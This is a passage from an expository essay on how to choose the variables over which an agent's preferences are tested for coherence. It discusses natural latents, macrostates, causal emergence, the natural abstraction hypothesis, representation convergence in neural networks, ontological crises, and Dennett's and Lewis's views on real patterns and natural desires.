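A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, meaning that any other variable that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ contains at least as much information. If two variables are natural latents for the same observations, each determines the other, so they differ only in how they label the same information.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latent variables, each of which mediates. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, Bob's mediator determines it, as we have just seen. Conversely, suppose she has the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once we know X₁, so Alice's latent must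 be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and it therefore satisfies redundancy.

The guarantee works in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain details that Alice's leaves out. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂.

### A coin and a gas

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

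The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because we can read it off the first batch and nearly always guess it from the second, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

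We can check the 0.058 roughly by hand. From a batch of 1,000 flips, we can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and the uncertainty there is close to one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Batches with 520 heads and 900 heads have the same median but lead us to expect very different second batches. The bias is a better candidate, since two large batches give nearly the same estimate of it. But a single flip gives little information about the bias, so the bias is approximately natural for large batches and not for individual flips.

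For a gas in equilibrium, the observations are the detailed states of separate chunks, each containing many molecules. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from any one chunk, so temperature is approximately redundant. Chaos makes the other details of distant chunks nearly independent once we know the temperature, so temperature also mediates. Similarly, if part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over time while chaos scrambles the rest, that part is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states.

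### Macrostates that predict their own future

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, start with whatever an observer can measure and wants to predict. They put two histories of measurements in the same state if both give the same probabilities for all future measurements. Once we know which state a system is in, knowing its past measurements as well doesn't improve our predictions of future ones.

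This can add variables or remove them. The position of a particle moving at constant velocity isn't enough to predict its next position, but two successive positions reveal the velocity, so the states must include velocity. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules are the same either way up. An observer who records which way up they are can drop that distinction without making worse predictions.

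For any set of starting measurements, there is exactly one coarsest set of states that predicts as well as possible, and the physics determines which set that is. Specifying one of these states can take far less information than specifying the microstate. Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon whose temperature, pressure and number of atoms are fixed. Specifying its internal energy takes 33.3 bits, while specifying its microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. About 87% of the information in the energy helps to predict the energy a millisecond later, whereas only about half the information in the microstate helps to predict the microstate even a nanosecond later.

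This criterion's main weakness is that it depends on the starting measurements. An observer who measures nothing can put everything into one state, which predicts its own future perfectly. Shalizi and Moore accept this, writing that "Nature has no preferred questions." But the dependence is a serious problem for a coherence test, because an analyst who tries to predict which menus a diner will see will end up with states that include menus. Natural latents have a similar problem, since someone has to choose X₁ and X₂.

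### Causal emergence

The theory of causal emergence favours descriptions in which causes have reliable effects. Hoel (2025) explains in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that the original 2013 version relies on a measure called effective information. To calculate it, we imagine setting a system to each of its states with equal probability, then work out how much knowing that state reduces our uncertainty about the next one. The best description is the grouping of states with the highest effective information.

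Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, discusses a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, while the eighth state always leads back to itself. The effective information is 0.54 bits out of a possible 3, or 18%. If we group the first seven states together, we get two groups, each of which always leads back to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit out of a possible 1.

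*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critical assessment of the theory, objects that the equal probabilities come from outside the system. In the example, the eighth state has a probability of 1/8 when the system is described as eight states, but 1/2 when it is described as two groups. If we keep its probability at 1/8 in both descriptions, the two groups have 0.54 bits of effective information, the same as the eight states, so the whole gain came from changing the probabilities.

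Hoel replies that each level of description needs its own set of interventions. Otherwise, to judge how well a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to consider how many atoms each contains. His 2025 version measures effective information as a share of its maximum, and he reports that with this measure, the gains also appear under other choices of probabilities. In the example, the share rises from 18% to 54% even when we keep the probability at 1/8, but only because the maximum falls from 3 bits to 1. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) found gains from coarse-graining with more than a dozen other measures, so the effect isn't limited to effective information.

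Another objection, from Dewhurst, is that grouping states makes our interventions more predictable without giving the system any new causal powers. This seems right, but it matters little for a coherence test, which needs only a good description. A bigger problem is that Hoel's new version credits several levels at once, so an analyst who wants a single set of outcomes needs a further rule for choosing one. The search is also difficult, because even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways (*Engineering Emergence*, 2025).

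### The pointers problem

These criteria identify variables that are good for predicting or intervening. A coherence test also needs variables that an agent's preferences could be about. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables in people's models of the world.

People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound. They don't just care about the light and sound, because someone who wants a friend to be happy isn't satisfied if the friend only looks happy. They don't care directly about molecules either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They can also care about strangers they will never meet or affect, so no choice they make will reveal how much those strangers matter to them.

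The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, these latent variables correspond to in the world. "Tree" seems to correspond to something, since examining one tree tells us about others, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern. But if someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that desire.

Natural latents could solve part of this problem. If a person cares about a natural latent, an analyst who makes the same predictions can work out that latent from any model that fully explains the connection between the observations. The analyst doesn't need to copy the person's model.

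To restrict preferences to natural latents, let x be a detailed outcome and let Λ₁(x), …, Λₖ(x) be the values of the natural latents in it. We then allow only utility functions of the form

U(x) = u(Λ₁(x), …, Λₖ(x)).

This is the earlier rule U(x) = u(φ(x)), but the theory of natural latents now determines the map φ. The analyst may choose any u but can't add variables to the list. Redundancy is essential because it ensures that a detailed outcome has a definite value for each latent. Mediation alone doesn't ensure this, since even 2,000 flips don't determine a coin's exact bias.

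Writing out the list is still hard for everyday outcomes. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes existing work on natural latents for being too vague about how the mathematics applies to its examples.

### Judging a thermostat

A well-insulated room stays at the same temperature unless a machine heats or cools it. A working thermostat warms the room from 18°C to 20°C, cools it from 22°C to 20°C, and does nothing at 20°C. A utility function that is highest at 20°C and falls on either side fits these choices. A broken thermostat heats the room from 18°C to 22°C, cools it back to 18°C, and starts again. If having more energy is better than having less, no utility function over temperature and energy fits this cycle.

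If the outcomes are microstates, the test can't distinguish the broken thermostat from the working one. Both pass, because in practice the room never returns to the same microstate.

Temperature and energy aren't always enough. Many household thermostats turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. At 20°C, such a thermostat keeps heating if the heating is already on, but does nothing if it is off. If we look only at temperature and energy, this seems inconsistent, because the thermostat sometimes uses energy to warm the room from 20°C to 21°C and sometimes doesn't. Shalizi and Moore's method would add the position of the switch, because we need it to predict the room's temperature. If we also count wear on the switch, the choices make sense, because starting a new warm-up takes extra flips of the switch and finishing one doesn't.

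Adding these variables doesn't make the broken thermostat coherent, because it returns to the same temperature and switch position with less energy and a more worn switch.

### From prediction to goals

Temperature seems the right variable for a thermostat partly because we know what thermostats are for. The theorems don't show that an unfamiliar agent's goals are about natural latents. The proof that Alice's latent must be natural depends on Bob being free to use a latent that isn't natural, such as X₁ itself. Bob predicts just as well as Alice, and his goals could be about the details her latent leaves out.

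Someone who has bet on the 700th flip of Carol's coin cares about such a detail. If outcomes record only the coin's bias, winning and losing the bet are the same outcome, so a gambler who pays a penny to switch to the winning side has wasted it. One could reply that the result also leaves traces in the gambler's wallet, the casino's accounts and both parties' memories. We could learn who won from any of these, so the result may be a natural latent for that set of observations.

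But this reply also applies to the diner who pays $3 to trade toppings in a circle. The diner and the waiter remember the trades, and the bill lists them. The history of trades may therefore be a natural latent across these records, and if we include it in the outcomes, the diner passes the test. So naturalness can exclude the positions of molecules without excluding the history of trades. To exclude the history too, we need some reason to think the diner doesn't care about it.

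On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth offered a partial link between prediction and goals. He suggested that the agents we find interesting mostly try to affect things far away. Only some information survives over a long distance, so such an agent can influence distant things only through the variables that carry that information. He added that his mathematics didn't yet deal explicitly with agents. The argument is a good reason to expect agents to act through natural variables, but what an agent can affect doesn't determine what it wants. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they can do nothing about it and will never find out.

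## Whether different observers settle on the same variables

If a human and a machine choose different natural variables, the same agent could pass the human's coherence test and fail the machine's, and nothing would settle which test was right. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, this will rarely happen, because capable minds will learn roughly the same variables.

### What a gas looks like to different observers

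Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, objected in a conversation with Wentworth that pressure seems useful only to those who already care about the things it affects. The microstates of a gas can be grouped by pressure, but an observer who cares where one particular molecule is would group them differently. Knowing the pressure gives that observer almost no information about the molecule's position.

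Wentworth replied that observers can't freely choose which macrostates to track. They start from what they can measure, and then they can only discard information. Collisions quickly magnify any error in a molecule's measured position, so an observer who wants to predict where the molecule will be in a minute can do no better than use the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the observer wants to predict only some very fine detail of its position, no feasible measurement or summary helps.

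Soto accepted this and concluded that if the best summary depends on what an observer can measure, observers with different senses may need different summaries. Wentworth agreed.

This seems to conflict with Wentworth (2025), who says in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that it makes no difference whether the observer of a gas is a human, a superintelligence or an alien. We can reconcile the two by reading the later claim as an upper limit on prediction. After a short time, no observer can predict more about the gas than its energy, volume and number of particles allow. That limit depends on the gas, but an observer with poor senses may not reach it.

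Soto also asked whether an AI with a goal about molecules might develop abstractions that we don't understand. Wentworth compared the situation to a game in which players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, it is useful to gather resources and information and to build general-purpose tools. He expects agents with goals like this to learn many abstractions and to pick up others when they need them, as humans learned to use infrared light without being able to see it. Soto found this plausible but wanted a quantitative argument for how similar the resulting abstractions would be, which neither of them had.

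### Choices in physics

Physicists also make choices when they coarse-grain. In Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a macrostate is k log W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microstates in the macrostate. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many microstates. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possible values into small cells and count the cells, but classical theory doesn't determine how big the cells should be.

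This choice matters little. Each atom has three coordinates for position and three for velocity, so halving the width of the cells multiplies W by 2^(6N) for a gas of N atoms. That adds the same amount to the entropy of every macrostate with N atoms, so the differences in entropy between them stay the same.

The choice of which differences to count matters more. Suppose a partition in a box separates two isotopes of argon at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, an observer who can't tell the isotopes apart sees no change. An observer who can tell them apart will say that the entropy has risen, and could have used the mixing to do work. Collisions don't change the number of atoms of each isotope, so the second observer is using a real feature of the gas that the first one misses.

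The natural variables also depend on the timescale. Over a minute, the number of atoms in a sealed box is constant, but over a century some may leak out. Physics therefore does a lot to determine the natural variables, but only once we specify what the observer can measure and how far ahead they want to predict.

### Harwood's pixel game

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that two systems will form the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With that many conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

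To isolate the effect of goals, he imagines a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor and can change the colour of the square it is on. Player A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Player B scores a point for each black square in the central 4-by-4 block and each white square on the rim. With unlimited memory, a player could store a separate rule for every square. If memory is scarce, A will probably sort the squares into top and bottom, and B into centre and rim. Each half has eight central squares and ten on the rim, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is central.

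The example is a weaker objection than it looks, because the squares start out random and no square carries information about any other. The grid therefore has no natural variables for the players to find. One reader pointed out that the categories come from the scoring rules, and that players sharing a grid would each need the other's categories to predict what the other would do.

Wentworth replied that the hypothesis doesn't require agents to have similar goals or constraints, though their goals have to reward general-purpose ability. He said that if capable agents with different goals failed to converge, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. He thinks each environment has one discrete set of natural abstractions, and that highly capable agents can use nearly all of them while weaker agents use subsets. An agent could make accurate predictions by simulating every particle,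 but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Using categories that don't fit the world would take much less, but the agent's predictions would be worse. Wentworth expects reasoning that is accurate and needs little computation to use natural abstractions.

If he is right, an analyst can draw up a single list of candidate variables for a coherence test, but still has to find out which of them a particular agent uses. A bacterium that ignores a variable on the list may be unable to detect it.

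### What the theorems leave open

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, review the evidence for the hypothesis. They use a gear with rotational speed ω and temperature T to explain what it would mean for the set of natural abstractions to be discrete. Some minds might track ω, some T and some both, but almost none would track only a mixture such as 3ω + 2T.

They found no theorem that establishes this, and none showing that different minds learn the same abstractions or that the information relevant far away fits in a small summary. Wentworth had called that last claim "basically proven", but he conceded that he had been overexcited and basically agreed with all three criticisms. He also agreed that theorems about infinite distances don't cover most abstractions of interest, since a gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy. His later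 work on natural latents deals with part of this problem by allowing for approximation.

Jenner and colleagues also object that the definitions depend on how we divide a system into variables. In a simplified version of their example, two particles are either both at position +1 or both at −1, with equal probability. If the variables are the two positions, we can work out either one from the other, so they share one bit of information. We could equally describe the system by its centre of mass, which is +1 or −1, and the distance between the particles, which is always 0. Knowing one of these variables doesn't help us predict the other, so they share no information.

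Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, so it is natural to divide the world into small neighbouring regions. This would rule out variables that combine the states of five distant places. Jenner replied that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and that this seems perfectly reasonable. Locality probably excludes most bizarre descriptions but still allows more than one.

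The review's other main complaint was that there had been no major tests of the hypothesis nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it. Wentworth said he had run some fairly simple checks on small neural networks and had other informal evidence. He added that it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing while the theory is unsettled. Nate Soares also expressed doubts in *A rough and incomplete review* (2023). He discussed a problem he had pointed out to Wentworth and said he had the impression that Wentworth's other technical claims about natural abstractions had similar issues, though he couldn't explain those as clearly.

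### Do neural networks converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea and tested it on a larger scale. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, so we can measure how far apart it places any two inputs. They compared these distances in vision models and language models, and found that more capable language models were more similar to the vision models.

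One of their measures, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image, it compares a list of the 10 other images that the vision model places closest to it with a list of the 10 other captions that the language model places closest to its caption. The score is the average share of image-caption pairs that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 1%. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs and runs from 0 to 1.

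Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size can inflate such scores. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises CKA even between unrelated models. They also have more layers, or stages of processing, which gives more chances of a good match by luck, since researchers usually report the best match between any two layers.

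To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that images no longer matched their captions, and recorded the scores that arose by chance. If s is the score on the unshuffled inputs and τ is a threshold that chance scores rarely exceed, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. A score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity to vision models correlated with the language model's ability:

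| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities among all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotating one model's representation to fit the other's | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which inputs are closest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall structure. They say the overall trend largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 still indicates some trend.

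Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a real trend. Among the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the network, calibration did not reverse CKA's trend with model size. They consider it an open question whether overall structure is converging.

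Shi and colleagues also examine a study by Koepke and colleagues, who found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger sets of inputs and inferred that models share only coarse structure. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 images but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so adding images without adding neighbours tests agreement about finer differences. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs, overlap stayed nearly stable.

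*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) uses a measure meant to capture large-scale structure without relying on exact distances. The measure links all the inputs into a single network of the shortest possible total length and counts the links that two models share. The paper finds convergence on this measure too. But such a network always links every input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The measure therefore adds little to nearest-neighbour overlap.

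*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, is more sceptical. Untrained models with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity between language models therefore seems to come from their shared design, and training made them less alike. This probably matters less for comparisons between vision and language models, because an image and its caption have nothing obvious in common until a model has learned something about both.

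*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. That seems to fit the evidence better. The photographs and captions in these tests record what people noticed at human scale, so agreement about them is weak evidence that a mind with very different senses would settle on the same variables.

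None of these measures directly tests for natural variables. Two models could both represent a mushroom pizza as more similar to a pepperoni pizza than to a bus, without either having a variable for toppings. The results make it more likely that an analyst and a neural network will treat the same things as similar, but a coherence test also requires boundaries between outcomes.

### Shared variables and strange goals

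Even if all capable minds used the same variables to predict the world, their goals might not be easy to describe in those variables. Harwood asked Wentworth whether an agent that wants particular atoms in particular positions would still use natural abstractions, because they are the practical way to get things done, and Wentworth said it would. On his reading, then, the hypothesis is about the concepts agents use to plan and predict, and their final goals may be quite unnatural.

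Harwood suggests a theorem that would show that an agent can't pursue a goal any better than chance unless the goal is about natural abstractions. This might hold for goals about the position of a gas molecule an hour from now, which nobody can predict or control, but it would fail for many other strange goals. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many pizzas as possible with an odd number of mushroom slices would need to understand ovens, money and customers as well as any restaurant owner does, and it could be very successful.

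Suppose this machine pays $1 to swap a mushroom pizza with 12 slices for one with 11. An analyst who describes outcomes only by toppings and money will say that it wasted a dollar. The analyst could add whether the number of slices is odd or even, but only after studying the machine's choices, and natural variables were appealing because we could choose them without doing that.

### When an agent's ontology changes

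An agent may also change its own variables as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines how this affects the agent's goals. Suppose a machine models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. The machine then faces an ontological crisis, because its utility function refers to things its model no longer includes.

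De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new ontology into the old one. Let φ(i, j) be the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i. If the old utility function is U₀, the new one is

U₁(j) = the sum over all old states i of U₀(i) × φ(i, j).

This extends the rule U(x) = u(φ(x)) to cases where a detailed state doesn't clearly belong to one cell. The agent values each new state according to the old states it might correspond to.

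To find φ, de Blanc uses a second map, from the old ontology to the new one. A computer searches for the pair of maps that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about what the agent will observe and about the effects of its actions. The search does not use the names of the states or the agent's goals.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search was approximately:

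| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its new ones come from the last row, which is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. As expected, it still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

The middle of the corridor is harder to translate. Suppose the agent in new location 3 uses the old model to predict what happens if it moves right. The first map places it in old location 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so the old model predicts that it will reach old location 3 or 4. Translating back with the second map assigns a probability of only about 36% to new location 4, where the agent will actually go, and about 50% to the right-hand end. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for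 large ontologies.

The search ignores goals, so the method translates strange goals as readily as sensible ones. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in old location 3. Its new utilities would come from the third row, making new location 4 worth 1 and new location 3 worth about a half, so it would pay a little to move from new location 3 to new location 4. An analyst who still used the four-location map, and counted both places as old location 3, would see the agent pay to stay where it was.

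## The intentional stance and real patterns

If we describe a diner as a collection of molecules, we find forces and collisions but no preferences, so there is nothing to test for coherence. Preferences appear only in a coarser description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such a description is correct, and the system has goals, if we can predict the system well by assuming that it has them.

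### Three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to observe, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

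Dennett holds that if we can predict something's behaviour reliably and in abundance by attributing beliefs and desires to it, it really has them. He excludes a lectern. We could say that it wants to stay where it is and correctly predict that it won't move, but we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the desire to fit. Shah's utility function for arbitrary behaviour has the same fault, because it is constructed to fit behaviour that is already known.

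Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had about the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would be missing a real pattern, however good their predictions were. "An order for 500 shares" is a coarse cell, like a macrostate, and the market's response depends almost entirely on which cell the movements fall in.

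### Stripes and noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone can find that description. In his example, he prints ten rows of 90 dots, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and lets a computer add random noise. Copying the result dot by dot takes 900 bits, so it contains a real pattern if some description of it takes fewer.

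Suppose we need 50 bits to state the rule for the stripes and 10 to state how many dots break it. We can then identify the exceptions by numbering every possible set of that many dots and giving only the number of the right set, which takes fewer bits than listing each exception's position at 10 bits apiece. With k exceptions, this takes log₂ C(900, k) bits, where C(900, k) is the number of ways to choose k dots from 900.

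| Dots that break the rule | Copying every dot | Rule plus list of exceptions | Rule plus number of the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 900 bits | 150 bits | 130 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 900 bits | 960 bits | 478 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 900 bits | 2,310 bits | 785 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 900 bits | 4,560 bits | 955 bits |

Someone who knew only the first method would see no saving at 10% noise and wrongly conclude there was no pattern. At 50% noise, neither method saves anything, because the noise has destroyed the stripes.

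We can use a much shorter description if we accept some errors. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many mistakes. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his calculations take much longer. Both can make money if they choose their odds sensibly, and Jones may make more because he has time to place more bets. Which pattern is better depends on how much money the errors lose and how much time the calculations take.

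### Gliders

John Conway's Game of Life shows how a coarse description can introduce new objects. Each cell of a grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. A single rule determines everything that happens. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off.

A glider is a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. To find its position after 400 steps on a 200-by-200 grid, we could update all 40,000 cells 400 times, for a total of 16 million updates, or we could move the glider 100 cells along the diagonal. The shortcut fails if the glider hits something.

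In principle, one can build a computer out of gliders and similar objects and program it to play chess. Predicting its next move cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. It is far easier to ask which move is best and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, and it works on the whole arrangement even though no cell wants to win.

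### Two patterns in one person

Dennett argues that even if having beliefs means being predictable in this way, whether someone has them does not depend on who is watching. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but on his view how well it works is an objective fact.

Dennett accepts a more limited dependence on the observer. Suppose Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Each man is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find a way to improve his account. Dennett says the patterns they describe are then equally real, and no deeper fact settles which desires are hers. He also describes two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore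 about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks there is no answer to which program it is really running.

This matters for coherence because a choice that is a lapse on Brown's account may be just what Ella wants on Jones's. Dennett expects such conflicts to be negligible in practice for people, because fewer interpretations fit complex behaviour. A simple thermostat could as easily regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it also bought fuel and looked for shivering people, we would find it hard to interpret it as controlling anything but warmth. We should therefore expect more disputes about the goals of simple systems than complex ones.

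### Is a useful pattern a real one?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists as structures in the brain. Dennett replies that natural selection can produce order without anything storing the rule. For example, it shaped birds' wings to follow the principles of aerodynamics. He also contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, since people have grown rich by selling astrological patterns but not by betting on them.

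*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) argues that neither compression nor successful prediction separates real patterns from bogus ones. We can split any data into any pattern we like plus a remainder. Which pattern compresses the data best depends partly on noise from unrelated causes, so a pattern produced by a real structure might compress the data from one experiment but not another. McAllister adds that requiring a pattern to hold up in new data only sets an arbitrary limit on noise. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

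He seems right that compression can miss a real cause. But Dennett's limits aren't arbitrary. They require a description to be shorter than the raw data or to predict better than chance, and most patterns we could make up meet neither requirement. And a coherence test only needs a description that predicts the agent's choices, not a list of every cause.

James Ladyman and Don Ross add a requirement that real patterns must not be redundant. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, show that under the original definition, a real pattern padded with random digits can still count as real. In their repair, K(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces the data D when it has P as an input. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P such that

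K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P).

In other words, once we have P, adding Q doesn't shorten the program. If toppings alone predict a diner's choices, we don't need "topping plus the colour of the waiter's tie".

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is misleading in one respect, because gliders show up only in the grid, whereas real objects show up in several independent kinds of data, as temperature does. An analyst could apply this test to outcomes by splitting "staying at home" into two outcomes only if Maurice's fear of cowardice also shows up in his other choices.

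### Does compression depend on a language?

The length of a description depends on the language. We could invent a language in which the single letter F stands for one arrangement of 900 dots. Dennett answers that the language must be able to name every possible arrangement. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so most names would have to be about as long as the raw data.

There is also a more general answer. If K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that produce data x in two general-purpose programming languages, then

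|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the languages but not on x. We can always add a translator to a program, and c is roughly the length of the translator. Suñé and Martínez conclude that the choice of language doesn't make compressibility any less objective. This is convincing for large amounts of data. But in the example with 25% noise, the stripes saved only 115 bits, and a translator could easily be longer than that. Two analysts with only a short record of an agent's choices might therefore disagree about whether it contains a pattern.

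In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's treatment of high-level models as compressed data. He has since proposed instead that a pattern is less real the more complicated an interpretation we need to find it in a physical system. We could match a rock's successive temperatures to the moves of a chess game, but our interpretation would have to contain the whole game. Millhouse's own example of a spurious pattern, in an article from the Santa Fe Institute, is a signal in a dead salmon's brain scan that correlated with seeing things from another's perspective.

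This test also counts against Shah's utility function, since the function contains the agent's whole policy. But the test still has the problem of language, because an interpretation's complexity also depends on the language we write it in.

### Lewis and natural desires

David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), argues that no amount of behaviour can reveal what someone wants unless we favour some interpretations from the start. Suppose Ann will never learn what became of a lost friend, and nothing she does will affect the friend. Here are two interpretations of her:

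| | Friend is happy | Friend is miserable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 90% likely, worth 10 | 10% likely, worth 0 | 9 |
| Perverse | 10% likely, worth 0 | 90% likely, worth 10 | 9 |

Ann has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both possibilities, so swapping both their probabilities and their values changes no prediction about what she will do. Lewis shows that we can do this with any possibilities she can't tell apart and in which she acts the same way. We can therefore always turn a sensible interpretation into a perverse one that fits equally well.

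Lewis's solution is that the correct interpretation must also be charitable, which includes favouring desires for natural properties. We should take people to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life lasting an even number of weeks. The two desires recommend the same choices to anyone who knows they were born on a Tuesday. For Lewis, favouring the natural one is part of what makes it true that someone has one desire and not the other, rather than a guess about human psychology.

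Strange desires are still possible, but we need evidence to attribute them. Lewis says that someone can decide to follow a bizarre rule of arithmetic to tease philosophers, but they must do or think something that fits badly with ordinary addition. The machine that makes pizzas with an odd number of mushroom slices provides this kind of evidence by paying to swap 12 slices for 11.

The main argument for this view is that people seem to have fairly definite thoughts, and that fit with behaviour alone can't explain this. Hilary Putnam had argued that any further constraint would just be more theory, which we could reinterpret like the rest. Lewis replies that the constraint comes from the properties themselves, not from anything we say about them. Dennett would question the first premise, since he thinks there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person wants.

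Scholars also disagree about what Lewis meant. Many think he held that a word's meaning is the best compromise between naturalness and the way people use it. Brian Weatherson gives four arguments against this interpretation in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. Lewis's account is also hard to apply. He makes naturalness a matter of degree and says we must trade it off against fit, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each. An analyst therefore can't tell how many odd choices should outweigh the presumption that an agent wants something ordinary.

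### When a cycle is a defect

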